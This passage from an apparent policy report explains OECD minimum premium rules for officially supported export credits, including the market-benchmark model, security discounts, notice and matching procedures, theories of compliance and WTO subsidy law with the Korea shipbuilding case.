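The minimum premium is the amount due if the borrower pays it all when it first draws on the loan, but many borrowers pay over time. Finnvera, the Finnish agency, normally charges its guarantee premium on each disbursement, and a state that lends directly often adds the premium to the interest rate. EXIM charges a higher fee if the borrower pays as it draws the loan, to make up for the delay.

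Agencies convert an up-front premium into a yearly margin using discount rates that Participants have agreed for each currency, according to the OECD's *Financing terms and conditions*. If any premium falls due after the repayment period begins, the worked deal uses the five-year rate, which was 0.55% for yen and 6.80% for Hungarian forint in the list published by the OECD (2024). At those rates, 8.73% up front is worth roughly 1.4% a year on the outstanding debt in yen and 1.9% in forint. Someone checking another state's price therefore has to know the currency before deciding whether a margin is too low.

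The borrower may also add the premium to the loan. If the cover extends to this extra debt, the agency charges premium on it too, which raises the government's premium in the worked deal from $8.73 million to about $9.6 million.

### Common errors

The following errors are easy to make because each gives a plausible figure. The examples use the worked deal with 95% cover and standard insurance, unless otherwise noted in the table.

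| Error | Wrong minimum | Correct minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten-year repayment period as it stands when the government repays most of the loan late | 8.73% | 10.06% |
| Pricing a full guarantee for the government by scaling up from 95% to 100% and leaving out the surcharges | 9.19% | 9.69% |
| Taking 35% for security off the company's whole premium instead of the buyer part | 8.34% | 11.40% |
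| Adding the factors for movable and fixed assets together | 11.19% | 11.81% |
| Taking 20% for local currency off the company's whole premium instead of the country part | 10.27% | 11.09% |
| Refusing the government the term adjustment because repayment takes only ten years | 8.89% | 8.73% |

When instalments are unequal, the agency replaces the repayment period with (average life − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, where the average life is the average time from the start of the repayment period until the borrower repays each dollar. Equal half-yearly instalments over ten years have an average life of 5.25 years, so the formula gives ten years. The Arrangement permits an average life of up to 6.5 years on a ten-year loan if the project's cash flow justifies it, which is equivalent to a repayment period of 12.5 years and a horizon of 13.5 years.

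The error over security is the easiest to spot because it makes a B-rated company cheaper to cover than its own government. An agency that refuses the term adjustment breaks no rule, since agencies may always charge more than the minimum, but the exporter could lose the order as a result.

The premium is a percentage of the loan, which is normally smaller than the export contract because the buyer itself must pay at least 15% of the price. In Germany's published example, a €1 million order leads to a loan of €850,000, and the 3.64% premium is €30,940.

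The horizon can change after the agency has signed. If construction delays stretch the disbursement period in the worked example from two years to four, the horizon grows to 12 years and the government's minimum rises by about $550,000, to 9.28%. Germany treats its initial premium as provisional and recalculates it from the actual horizon once the borrower has drawn the whole loan.

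## Pricing cover for borrowers in rich countries

The formula for categories 1 to 7 does not apply to borrowers in rich countries. The Participants treat country risk there as negligible, so nearly all the risk lies with the borrower, and banks and bond investors already price that risk. A state that guarantees a loan to a Canadian railway is therefore less likely to fill a gap in the market than one that guarantees a loan to a Kenyan railway. It could also undercut private lenders and take their business, so the rule for these deals starts from private prices.

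The OECD text calls a deal with a borrower in a rich country a market benchmark transaction. The borrower or guarantor must be in a category 0 country, meaning a high-income OECD country or a high-income euro area country, though a few multilateral institutions also count. The category extends beyond the very richest economies, and EXIM's list includes Chile, Greece, Hungary and Poland. The goods can go to any country. For example, the rules apply if a German parent company guarantees a loan to its Egyptian subsidiary and the agency prices the deal on the parent's credit.

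From 2011 to early 2017, agencies had a list of market prices they could use for comparison, but no numerical minimum. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)779* (2016) noted that these guidelines left significant room for interpretation and that practices had diverged. An agency could choose a comparison that supported a low premium. The common model that the Participants adopted in 2016, after more than five years of negotiations, sets a minimum premium for every credit rating and loan length.

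### Choosing a market price

According to the OECD's *Information note for guidance on premium rules for officially supported export credits* (2026), the agency chooses one of five permitted kinds of market price and compares it with the model's minimum. It then checks that the result is no lower than the minimum actuarial premium, which is based on past default rates.

| Permitted market price | What it measures | Can it justify a price below the model? |
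|---|---|---|
| **Uncovered part of the export credit** | What private lenders charge on the part of the loan that has no state cover | Only in a qualifying syndicate |
| **Borrower's credit default swaps** | What investors pay each year for a contract that compensates them if this borrower defaults | Yes |
| **Borrower's bonds** | The extra yield investors demand on this borrower's debt | Yes |
| **Comparable loans** | The cost of a similar commercial loan, either new or resold by one bank to another | Only in a qualifying syndicate |
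| **Market curves** | Average prices for a whole sector or class of borrower | No |

The list is in Annex VII of the January 2026 text, although Article 21 c) cites Annex VIII by mistake.

The model counts as a market curve, and an agency may use it without looking for any other price, so the model's figure is the minimum premium in most deals.

### How the model works

The model appears on the OECD's website as the TCMB-BAP calculator. It combines two estimates of what a borrower's risk should cost, both in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year.

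The bond premium is the difference between the yield on US companies' dollar bonds and the dollar swap rate, a standard reference rate for fixed-rate borrowing. The model uses senior unsecured bonds that match the borrower's credit rating and the loan's length, and averages their prices over twelve months. The actuarial premium is calculated from default rates recorded by the rating agencies Moody's, S&P and Fitch. For each rating, the model averages the three agencies' default rates over the length of the loan and divides the result by the number of years.

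- Actuarial premium = yearly default rate × 50% × 1.2
- Minimum actuarial premium = the larger of the actuarial premium and 15 basis points
- Model minimum = the larger of (65% × bond premium + 35% × actuarial premium) and the minimum actuarial premium

The 50% is the model's assumption for the share of the debt a lender loses in a default, and the factor of 1.2 adds 20% for other costs.

Suppose bond investors charge 250 basis points for a given rating and 1% of such borrowers default each year. The actuarial premium is 100 × 50% × 1.2 = 60 basis points. The blend is 162.5 + 21 = 183.5 basis points a year. This exceeds the actuarial premium, so it is the model minimum.

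For a very safe borrower, the limit of 15 basis points applies when the yearly default rate is below 0.25%. For other borrowers, the blend can be lower than the minimum actuarial premium only if bond investors charge less than the actuarial premium, which should be rare. The minimum actuarial premium therefore matters mainly when an agency uses one of the alternatives to the model.

In the example, the state may charge 27% less than the bond market for the same rating, even though the rule is meant to stop states from undercutting private lenders. The OECD does not explain the 65/35 split. One possible defence is that bond investors want extra return for the risk of having to sell at a bad time, which a state that holds its guarantee to the end does not face. But private lenders who need that extra return can still lose the business.

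### The OECD's example

The OECD works through a loan to a borrower rated BB+, paid out over one year and repaid over five, with 95% cover:

| | Premium per year | Same premium paid up front |
|---|---|---|
| **Model minimum** | 101 basis points | 2.92% |
| **Minimum actuarial premium** | 47 basis points | 1.39% |

The minimum on a $100 million loan is therefore $2.92 million, or $3.01 million if the borrower adds the premium to the loan. The yearly figures are for full cover, and the calculator multiplies them by 0.95 before converting them. It also uses the loan's average life instead of the horizon of risk. The average life here is 3.25 years, with half a year for disbursement and 2.75 years for repayment.

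The actuarial premium of 47 basis points implies that the model uses an annual default rate of about 0.78% for BB+ borrowers. Given that premium, the blend of 101 basis points implies a bond premium of about 130. The state's minimum is again more than a fifth below the bond market's average price for that rating.

The export credit agency supplies the credit rating, so it can still try to lower the minimum by rating the borrower generously. The limits are tighter here than in categories 1 to 7. The agency may go only one notch above an accredited rating agency's rating, for instance from BB+ to BBB-, and must notify the other Participants beforehand if it goes above the best such rating. If the borrower has no accredited rating, the agency may rate it at most two notches above its government. It must give advance notice only if it rates the borrower A- or better, or at least as highly as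 the government. An agency could therefore rate an unrated company in a AA country BBB+ without advance notice, even if BB would be more accurate.

### Using the borrower's own bonds or default swaps

An agency may charge less than the model's premium if investors charge the borrower less. Suppose the BB+ borrower has two suitable bonds, one with three years left that pays 70 basis points over the swap rate and one with four years left that pays 90. For a loan with an average life of 3.25 years, the agency interpolates between them and gets 75 basis points. This is below the model's 101 but above the minimum actuarial premium of 47, so the agency may charge it. The borrower then pays about 2.2% up front instead of 2.92%.

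Several conditions make it harder for an agency to choose a bond price that makes the borrower look safer than it is. The bonds must be senior, fixed-rate and publicly issued, with at least a year to run. At least $300 million of the bond must be outstanding if it is investment grade, and $150 million if it is not, because prices of thinly traded bonds are less reliable. The agency should average the price over a month. It may use the bonds of a parent, subsidiary or sister company if that company has the same credit rating as the borrower, or if the two are so closely tied that one could hardly fail without the other.

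The agency may also ignore these market prices when they are higher than the model's price. In one variant of the OECD's example, the borrower's bonds trade at 135 basis points. In another, its default swaps trade at 143. The calculator shows a minimum of 101 in both. If the bonds trade at 135 and the agency charges the model's price on a $100 million loan, it collects about $940,000 less up front than the bond price implies.

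A company that investors charge less to borrow than is usual for its rating can thus pay the market price, while one they charge more can pay the model's price. Investors often expect the second kind of company to be downgraded, and it has the most to gain from state cover. An agency that always charges the minimum will tend to attract such borrowers and undercharge them.

### Discounts for security

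Discounts for security are lower here than in categories 1 to 7. The limit is 15% for movable assets or 10% for fixed ones. Cash held in escrow by an independent party earns a further discount, up to a combined discount of 25%. For the BB+ borrower, the full discount reduces the model minimum from 101 to about 76 basis points. The discount applies to the whole premium because these borrowers pay nothing for country risk.

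The size of the escrow discount is unclear. The OECD's note gives it as 10 basis points, but the draft rules in the European Commission's *Bilag til Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om den holdning, Unionen skal indtage* (2016) gave it as 10%. The percentage is probably right, since 15% and 10% add up to the overall limit of 25%. The difference is negligible for a premium of 101 basis points, but for a premium of 300 basis points the discount would be 10 basis points under the OECD's note and 30 under the draft rules.

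### Syndicated loans

Large projects often borrow from a syndicate, a group of lenders that share one loan. If private lenders in the group take part of the same risk on the same terms, the price they accept is good evidence of what the risk is worth. The rules therefore let an agency match that price even if it is lower than the price the model gives.

This exception covers only project finance and loans secured on the asset they finance. Private lenders must provide at least 25% of the money without official support, and everyone must have the same financial terms and security. A single bank can meet the 25% minimum by leaving at least that share of its own loan uncovered.

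A state that lends directly must charge at least as much in interest and premium combined as the private lenders do. A state that provides a guarantee has to work out how much of the bank's price is for credit risk:

1. Take the bank's margin over the floating reference rate, say 180 basis points.
2. Subtract the bank's own funding cost. The most the agency may subtract is the five-year default swap price of the lowest-rated bank in the syndicate, provided that bank is rated BBB or higher. Suppose this is 68 basis points.
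3. Subtract the bank's administration costs, using no more than 15 basis points if they are unknown.
4. Check that the remaining 97 basis points are at least equal to the minimum actuarial premium.

At 97 basis points, the BB+ borrower in the OECD's example pays 2.80% up front.

The second step can lower the minimum guarantee premium when a weaker bank joins, even though the borrower's risk is unchanged. If a bank with a credit default swap price of 100 basis points joins on the same terms, the agency may subtract 100 instead of 68, which cuts the minimum premium from 97 to 65 basis points.

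Private lenders might also accept a low margin because they earn fees elsewhere in the deal. When private institutions guarantee part of the loan alongside the state, the OECD tells the agency to check that it is offered any payment or security those institutions receive. The agency must also compare their fees with those in similar deals.

An agency must notify the other Participants before it bases a premium on a syndicate's pricing, or before it charges less than the model premium because of the market pricing of the borrower's bonds or default swaps, or because of security. In all these cases, the premium for a guarantee must be at least the minimum actuarial premium. The European Commission's draft of December 2016 contained the model and all these exceptions but not that limit, so the Participants seem to have agreed on the limit later. Without it, investors' optimism in a boom could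 have pushed the state's price below its expected losses.

### The limit in a market panic

In a panic, bond investors may demand several times their usual premium. A model that tracked those premiums would make state cover very expensive just as private loans became scarce. The Participants therefore cap the model's premiums when its five-year premium for B-rated borrowers exceeds 1.35 times the average since 1993. Each premium can then be no more than 1.35 times its own long-term average.

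Suppose the long-term average for B-rated borrowers is 400 basis points, which puts the limit at 540. If a panic pushes the model's figure to 700, agencies may charge 540. But the premium cannot be lower than half the model's current figure, so if that figure reaches 1,200, the minimum is 600. It also cannot be lower than the rate that applied the year before.

While the limit is in force, states can charge much less than private lenders. That seems defensible when private lenders have largely withdrawn, because there is less business to take from them. But the trigger depends on prices, not on whether anyone is still lending.

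The model also reacts slowly because the OECD updates the calculator once a year. The 2026 version is valid from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027, so a panic that begins in March 2026 does not affect the minimum until February 2027. The minimum can stay high for another year after the panic has passed.

### What the rule depends on

A government cannot easily dispute a premium it dislikes, because the premium is based on what investors charge. The Participants also do not have to renegotiate whenever the market price of risk changes, since the model is updated with new prices every year. The minimum rates for categories 1 to 7, by contrast, have hardly changed since 2011.

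Negotiators still had to choose the 65% weight on the bond premium, the 50% loss, the extra fifth for costs and the 1.35 limit. In the first example, the weight affects the minimum more than the loss does. Assuming a 60% loss would raise the actuarial premium from 60 to 72 basis points, but the model minimum would rise only from 183.5 to 187.7. Keeping the loss at 50% and raising the weight to 80% would lift the minimum to 212.

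The rule also requires thousands of traded bonds, price records that go back to 1993 and default records for every credit rating, none of which has a counterpart for AI catastrophes. Even for export credits, the data are an imperfect fit, because the bond prices come from American companies outside the financial sector and the borrower may be a Polish utility or a Chilean bank. Anyone can use the calculator to check another state's minimum, but the OECD cannot publish the bond prices behind it because they are proprietary.

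### The complaint about higher costs

Industry objected soon after the rules took effect. TXF's *New OECD ECA regulation* (March 2017), a trade press article, reported that the rules raised the cost of cover for category 0 borrowers and gave borrowers elsewhere a significant premium advantage.

In their *Joint Business Position on the Modernization of the OECD Arrangement* (2019), Business at OECD, the European Banking Federation and the International Chamber of Commerce accepted that the model had put agencies on an equal footing, but said it had made shorter loans significantly more expensive. Borrowers in category 0 were paying more than borrowers with the same credit rating in category 1 and riskier countries. The groups asked the Participants to cap the premium at the category 1 level while they looked for a lasting solution, and opposed closing the gap by raising premiums in categories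 1 and 2.

Exporters and banks that lend with state cover gain from cheaper premiums, so their complaint about the cost is unsurprising. A rule against undercutting private lenders is also likely to raise premiums somewhat. The comparison with riskier countries is harder to dismiss, because a lender to a company in category 2 bears country risk as well as the company's own credit risk.

The OECD's BB+ example allows a check for one loan. With the same repayment terms and standard insurance, the formula for the other categories gives:

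| Location of the BB+ company | Minimum premium, paid up front |
|---|---|
| **Rich country** | 2.92% |
| **Category 1** | 3.07% |
| **Category 2** | 3.21% |

Here the company in the rich country pays least, as it should, but only by a small margin. If the model's figure rose from 101 to about 107 basis points, the company would pay more than one in category 1, and at about 112 it would pay more than one in category 2. One loan cannot show how common the problem was in 2017 or 2019, but the order can easily reverse when one scale follows the bond market and the other stays fixed.

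The cap that industry wanted would have removed the anomaly by letting states undercut private lenders whenever bond investors charged more than the category 1 rate. Adjusting the rates for categories 1 to 7 to match market prices would have addressed the cause, but some borrowers in those categories would have paid more.

The Participants do not appear to have replied publicly, and the 2023 reform did not address the complaint. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)456* (2022) listed only one change to premiums, a reduction for long loans that borrowers in rich countries do not get. According to the OECD, the reform also raised the maximum repayment term in high-income OECD countries from 8.5 years to the standard 15. Companies there can therefore take long loans now, but they pay the full premium on them.

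## Handling exceptions, matching and suspected breaches

An agency that wants to charge less than the usual minimum can use a reduction the rules allow, match a competitor's offer or ask the other Participants to agree to an exception. The present premium rules give it no general option to charge less simply by giving notice. The first version of the Arrangement was looser. *Memorandum From Timothy Deal of the National Security Council Staff* told the White House in 1978 that this version improved the procedures for giving notice when a country meant to depart from the guidelines.

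### Notice before a commitment

Before committing itself to a reduced premium on a credit of more than SDR 10 million, an agency must notify every other Participant. That threshold is about $13.5 million at the exchange rate in EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*, which covers 2025. The waiting period, in calendar days, depends on the reason for the lower premium:

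| Reason for the lower premium | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| **Using the categories of a guarantor in another country** | 10 days, or 20 if a Participant asks for a discussion |
| **Reducing country risk through local-currency lending or an offshore account** | 10 days, or 20 if a Participant asks for a discussion |
| **Putting a company in CC0 or SOV+, or rating it better than any accredited rating agency does** | 10 days |
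| **Giving a discount for security** | 10 days |
| **Relying on a syndicate's price, or charging a borrower in a rich country less than the model premium** | 10 days |

Suppose an agency wants to insure the $100 million loan to a category 5 government in local currency, which lowers the minimum premium from 8.73% to 6.98%. If it notifies the others on 1 June, it can commit on 11 June, or on 21 June if one of them asks for a discussion. It must then tell them what it decided, but it does not need their consent. For a $10 million loan, it could apply the same reduction without notifying anyone first.

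Once the waiting period has passed, a rival agency may offer identical terms, but it must announce this as early as possible. An agency that uses a reduction therefore shows its competitors the price at least ten days before it can commit. When it commits, it must report the deal with the reference number of its earlier notice, so that the others can compare the deal with the notice.

The OECD text also lets an agency soften the terms of a loan that is already in effect, even when it is not matching another offer, if the only purpose is to avoid or reduce losses. An agency could use this to give a struggling borrower more time, but not to win an order.

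### Common lines

A common line is an agreement among the Participants to use terms that differ from the standard rules. It can cover one deal, one country or a broader temporary measure. The procedure has four steps:

1. A Participant sends a proposal to the OECD secretariat, with details of the buyer, the project, the known competing bidders and the terms it wants. The secretariat circulates the proposal without the proposer's name, although it may reveal the name orally to a Participant that asks.
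2. The others have 20 calendar days to accept, reject or propose changes.
3. If nobody has rejected the proposal but some have not answered, they have another eight days. After that, silence counts as acceptance.
4. The common line takes effect three days after the secretariat announces it and lasts for two years, unless the Participants end it early or extend it.

A single objection blocks the disputed terms. A Participant counts as accepting them if it takes no position because none of its exporters has approached it, so objections will mostly come from governments whose own exporters stand to lose.

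Ukraine's income was too high for tied aid, which is aid linked to purchases from the donor's country. The Participants made an exception by common line, which EXIM reports made possible $430 million of tied aid in 2025. The Participants could also use a common line to let every member charge a lower premium in a particular tender, but the process can take 31 days, and many tenders will close sooner.

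### Challenging another Participant's offer

An agency that has received an application for support can ask a rival agency what terms it would offer. The rival must reply within seven calendar days and give as much information as possible.

If the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that a Participant's terms are more generous than the rules allow, it can start a special consultation. It informs the secretariat, which immediately passes the information on. The suspected Participant then has two working days to clarify its offer. After that, any Participant may request a special meeting, which the secretariat must organise within five working days. The disputed terms may not take effect until the outcome of the meeting.

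Suppose a rival offers standard insurance to the category 5 government for 7%. That is well below 8.73% but would be permissible for a loan in local currency. But a local-currency reduction on a $100 million loan requires ten days' notice. If no notice has arrived, the agency has good grounds to challenge the offer.

The rules contain no fine and no provision for a meeting that ends in disagreement. The suspension may be the more effective sanction, because a buyer with a financing deadline may choose another supplier during the dispute. The procedure applies only to offers by Participants, so an agency competing with an outsider has to rely on matching.

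### How to match an offer

Matching means offering the same terms as a competing government, even if they break the normal limits. A premium below the minimum then counts as complying with the Arrangement. To match another Participant, an agency should:

1. Make every reasonable effort to verify that the rival terms have state support. It can request a face-to-face meeting, and the other Participant must agree to the request within ten working days.
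2. Notify all other Participants of the terms it intends to support, using the notification procedure that applies to the rival's terms.
3. Wait for as long as that procedure requires. If the wait would run past the closing date for bids, the agency must instead announce its intention to match as early as possible.
4. Offer the same terms. If the Participant that made the original offer withdraws it or makes it less generous, that Participant must tell the others immediately.

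The steps for matching an outsider are almost the same. The agency follows the notification procedure that would have applied if a Participant had made the offer. It must still try to verify the terms, but the outsider has no duty to answer.

### An outsider offers 4%

Suppose the category 5 government wants to borrow the $100 million to buy turbines, and bids close on 30 June. On 1 June, an official tells an exporter from a Participant country that a state insurer from outside the Arrangement has offered cover for 4%. The exporter's agency would have to charge at least 8.73%.

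The official's claim is weak evidence because the government saves $4.73 million if the agency believes it. The agency writes to the outside insurer and gets no reply. That would be unsurprising, because neither of China's two agencies answered EXIM's request for 2025 data, although most of the nearly 30 agencies in its report did.

On 12 June the exporter obtains a copy of the insurer's offer. The agency checks that the 4% is the whole price, since the insurer might cover only 80% of a loss or the lender might charge more interest. It then notifies the other Participants.

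It is unclear which procedure applies. The lists of deals that require notice do not mention a plain 4% premium in a case like this, because no Participant could offer one. A cautious agency would wait ten days and commit on 22 June. If another Participant asked for a discussion, the agency might have to wait ten more days, until 2 July. That is after the bids close, so the agency could rely on its early notice and commit in time. Even if the document had arrived on 25 June, the agency could have given notice that day and still met the deadline. Finding proof is therefore likely to be harder than observing the waiting period.

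If claims and running costs on such loans average $6 million, the agency loses an average of $2 million by matching. It doesn't have to match. The government can now choose between the turbines on price and quality, and other Participants with exporters in the tender may also match the offer. The minimum for the next loan to this government is still 8.73%, unless another low offer appears.

### Does matching deter low offers or spread them?

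One view of matching is that it deters undercutting, because a state gains nothing from a low offer that its rivals copy. In the earlier turbine example, a state that alone cut its premium from 5% to 3% won five extra orders a year and lost $30 million. The table shows how the result changes if its rival keeps to 5% in general but matches some of the low offers:

| Share of orders the rival matches | Extra orders won | Total loss | Cost per extra order |
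|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | $30 million | $6 million |
| **Half** | 2.5 | $25 million | $10 million |
| **80%** | 1 | $22 million | $22 million |
| **All** | 0 | $20 million | – |

A state that values an order at $8 million would undercut a rival that never matched, but would stop if the rival matched more than one order in three. Matching can therefore discourage low offers even if agencies often fail to match in time.

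The opposite view is that matching lets one low offer pull every price down. This is likely when the prospect of losses does not deter the undercutting state. It may believe that the true cost of cover is 3%, or it may value influence in the buyer's country more than the money it loses. Matching by its rivals will not stop it, so the premium falls to 3% on every order it competes for, and its rivals bear losses too.

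Deterrence should work better among Participants than against outsiders. Participants classify countries jointly, so they have less reason to disagree about the cost of cover, and their notices make low offers easier to detect. An outsider can keep its terms secret and has not promised to respect the minimum.

The threat to match must also be credible. EXIM's charter makes the American threat more credible by requiring the bank to offer financing that is "fully competitive" with what foreign governments support. One of the bank's programmes is meant specifically for competing with China.

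There is little evidence on how often agencies match premiums. For tied aid, EXIM reports that no government made a matching offer in 2025 and that nobody had challenged an offer since 2009. EXIM credits the tied aid rules for this, but the lack of matching could also mean that governments find the procedure too hard to use.

### The business complaint of June 2026

Exporters lean towards the less flattering explanation. Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026) calls matching "often ineffective in practice", especially against outsiders. The group makes several complaints:

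- Outsiders can make offers with little warning, while agencies need time for internal assessments and sometimes have to coordinate with other governments.
- Exporters often cannot see a competitor's terms, which may be confidential, and so cannot prove that a state supports them.
- Agencies match a specific offer, but the competitor may also bring aid, a state investment fund or other benefits.
- Exporters, banks and agencies each have their own requirements, which is especially hard on small firms.
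- Governments seem to interpret the rules differently, so an exporter's chances depend on its home country.

The 4% tender supports the complaint about proof. The complaint about delay is weaker when applied to the formal waiting period, because an agency need not wait past the closing date. An exporter could still lose the order if the agency itself decides slowly. The group names no lost tenders and doesn't say how many requests failed, so the size of the problem is unknown.

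Business at OECD wants a faster procedure that also covers the wider benefits, and argues that this would encourage outsiders to join. That could happen if outsiders found that low offers no longer won them orders. But a weaker standard of proof would also make it easier for buyers to get lower premiums by inventing or exaggerating a rival offer, so premiums could fall even when no government had undercut them.

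### Why governments comply with a gentlemen's agreement

Governments do not sign or ratify the Arrangement, and any of them can leave by giving the secretariat 180 days' written notice. Leaving is too slow to help with most tenders, and the government would lose its say over country categories and common lines. But no one could stop it from leaving, so the question is why governments stay and mostly seem to follow the rules.

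Moravcsik divides cooperation into stages and explains each differently. The way a country organises its export finance shapes what its government wants from an agreement. Relative power then affects whose wishes prevail. The United States, for example, considered threatening to offer longer credits, and the Reagan administration asked Congress for a $300 million "war chest", partly to put pressure on France. Once governments have a deal, the value of information helps keep them in it.

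The notices could reduce undercutting, because a government that knows its rivals' terms does not have to cut its premium in case one of them has secretly offered less. An implied AI backstop would be much harder to monitor, because it has no offer document, stated price or signing date.

Moravcsik was writing mainly about interest rates, before minimum premiums existed. Governments can easily compare an interest rate with the agreed minimum. To check a premium, they also have to judge whether an agency has rated the borrower honestly, so the information they share is less complete.

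*The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation* (Levit, 2004) gives more weight to the agreement itself. Levit, a former lawyer at the US agency, starts with a simple model of self-interest in which, as in the turbine example, both governments can find it worthwhile to subsidise even though their subsidies cancel out. The waste grows with the cost of a subsidy, which might explain why governments began to discuss limits when subsidies became more expensive in 1973.

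However, the cost of subsidies fell back for most of the large exporting countries between 1973 and 1977, while cooperation grew. Levit concludes that self-interest may explain the first talks but not decades of compliance. Levit thinks a better explanation is that members adopt rules by consensus, tighten them gradually and talk to each other constantly. The rules also allow some exceptions, so a government under pressure can often still comply.

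Routine inside the agencies may also help keep deals within the rules. Staff at the US agency at first resisted the new premium system of 1999, and managers made every employee attend training on it. Levit later described the system as an embedded part of the agency, and could not recall a standard deal outside the rules in hundreds of credit committee meetings.

To measure compliance more widely, Levit scored each country from 0 to 4 on interest rates, repayment terms, loan size and premiums. Participants averaged 3.4 in 2003, and the G7 countries averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 at various dates from 1982 to 2003. The G7 scores before 2003 leave out premiums.

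The scores are based on the agencies' own websites, annual reports and entries in an OECD handbook, because data on individual deals are confidential. Levit argues that an agency has little reason to advertise limits that its customers dislike unless it applies them. That is a fair point about general policy, but an agency could publish the correct rates and still put a favoured borrower in too low a risk category without affecting the scores.

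The scores also have other possible explanations. The outsiders that Levit included averaged 3.0, and those applying to join the European Union averaged 3.4, the same as Participants. This may show how persuasive the rules are, but the applicants also expected to have to follow them soon. Levit left out many outsiders that did not comply, so the 3.0 average is too high for outsiders as a group.

The argument against self-interest as a reason to comply is also weaker than it looks, because Levit tests a model in which governments compete only once. Governments that expect to compete in tenders for decades have a reason to keep a bargain even in years when breaking it would do them little immediate harm, since rivals can retaliate later, and the right to match makes that retaliation lawful.

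### Recorded breaches

Congress requires EXIM to describe any financing reported to it that appears to break the Arrangement or exploit its loopholes for commercial advantage. Appendix G of the report on 2025 lists no cases. EXIM writes that there is anecdotal information about such programmes, but that nobody reported any case-specific information that year.

This fits Levit's finding of high compliance, but it is weak evidence for it. A case is listed only if someone learns a competitor's confidential terms and reports them to the American agency. Exporters who lack the proof needed to have a low offer matched will also struggle to document a breach.

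A Participant can also follow every premium rule and still undercut its rivals through a programme that those rules do not cover. ECDPM's *Using official export support in a crisis*, from a European think tank, describes how Participants' agencies responded to competition from outsiders such as China and India. They used the flexibility within the Arrangement and designed programmes outside it, including investment insurance and lending on market terms. EKF's *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a new credit war*, a paper on the Danish agency's website, warns that governments could restart a "race to the bottom" and calls for common rules that reach beyond export credits.

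## What trade law adds to the premium rules

The OECD minimum premium rules are a gentlemen's agreement, but a government that undercuts them may also be breaching a treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures. That treaty binds every WTO member, including China and other countries outside the OECD Arrangement. A member that suspects a breach can bring a case before a WTO panel. If the government loses and does not change its policy, the member that brought the case can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

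The agreement text in the Trade Compliance Center's *WTO* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that confers a benefit. A loan guarantee counts as a contribution even if the bank never makes a claim. The agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting, and the complaining country does not have to show that they caused harm.

Annex I lists examples of export subsidies. Item (j) covers guarantee and insurance programmes whose premiums are too low to pay for their long-term operating costs and losses. The Participants later built this test into the Knaepen Package. Item (k) covers official loans at less than the government's own cost of borrowing, if they secure a material advantage in credit terms. It exempts credits that follow the interest rate rules of an international agreement on export credits. Only the Arrangement fits this description, and countries outside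 it can use the exemption if they apply the same rules.

### Cost to the state and benefit to the borrower

Item (j) concerns what a programme costs the state, whereas the general definition of a subsidy depends on what the recipient gains. Article 14 measures the gain from a guarantee as the difference between what the borrower pays on the guaranteed loan, including fees, and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan without the guarantee. The article applies to countervailing duties, the extra tariffs that an importing country may put on subsidised goods, but WTO panels make a similar comparison with the market in other cases.

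Suppose a bank would charge a company 7% a year for a $100 million loan, or 4.5% with a state guarantee, because the bank could then rely on the state's credit. The state expects losses and running costs of 0.8% a year.

| Premium per year | Expected result for the state | Borrower's saving |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | $300,000 loss a year | $2 million a year |
| **1%** | $200,000 gain a year | $1.5 million a year |
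| **2.5%** | $1.7 million gain a year | None |

A premium of at least 0.8% but below 2.5% passes the cost test and fails the benefit test. The thresholds differ because private lenders want a return on the capital they put at risk and extra compensation for the chance that many loans will fail together. A state can leave both out of its price, although its taxpayers still bear the risk.

The OECD minimum itself can fall into this gap. In the earlier example of a rich-country borrower, the model's minimum covered expected losses and costs but was 66.5 basis points a year below the bond price. If the bond price is the right comparison, the borrower gains $665,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

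In the riskiest countries, private lenders may refuse to lend at any realistic price, so almost any guarantee that makes a loan possible confers a benefit. Coppens (2009), in *How Much Credit for Export Credit Support Under the SCM Agreement?*, concludes from the case law that support meant to complement the private market would in principle be prohibited, though Annex I allows some of it. This conflicts with the usual reason for having an export credit agency, which is to fill gaps in the market.

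Item (j) is also easier to satisfy because it applies to a whole programme. Suppose an agency guarantees ten $100 million loans, each with expected losses and costs of $5 million. It charges 5.5% on nine of them and 1% on the tenth, which supports a politically connected exporter. The agency collects $50.5 million, enough to cover the programme's expected losses and costs of $50 million, even though the tenth premium covers only a fifth of that loan's share. The OECD minimum applies to each deal separately and would normally rule out the 1% premium.

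### Korea's profitable guarantees

*Korea* (2005), a WTO panel report on a European complaint about Korean shipbuilding, dealt partly with guarantees from the Export-Import Bank of Korea. Buyers pay for a ship in instalments while the yard builds it. The bank promised to refund the instalments if the yard failed to deliver, and the yard paid for the guarantee.

The panel compared the Korean bank's prices with what commercial banks charged. Until March 1998 the bank had added nothing to its prices for the risk that a particular yard would fail. The panel found that this alone conferred a benefit, since no commercial guarantor would ignore that risk.

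To assess later guarantees, the panel needed comparable private ones. It accepted guarantees from banks that rarely issued them, but excluded two because a buyer had required the yard to use a particular bank, so the yard could not choose among banks. It also rejected the complaint about two guarantees for the Hanjin yard, because the Korean bank had taken collateral, the private bank had not, and nobody had shown how to adjust for the difference.

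Korea pointed out that its programme had been profitable from 1997 to 2002, and the European side did not dispute that premiums covered long-term costs. Korea argued that because item (j) condemns programmes that lose money, it permits those that do not. The panel disagreed, because a footnote to the agreement protects only measures that Annex I describes as not being export subsidies, and item (j) contains no such description. The panel therefore ruled that some of the guarantees were prohibited subsidies.

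The panel was also concerned about poorer countries. A bank lending under a state guarantee bases its interest rate on that state's creditworthiness, so a guarantee from a rich country lowers the rate more than one from a poor country. If covering costs were a complete defence, rich countries could lawfully support cheaper loans than poor countries could.

The ruling is an imperfect precedent for export credit guarantees, because the panel also found that refund guarantees are not export credit guarantees. Korea would therefore have lost this defence anyway. But the panel's reasoning about item (j) does not depend on the kind of guarantee.

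Korea warned that if the European side was right, several EU countries' own programmes broke the rules too. The panel declined to consider this. The warning may help explain why governments seldom bring such cases, since most of the likely complainants have an export credit agency that a rival could challenge in return.

### Brazil's case against American farm guarantees

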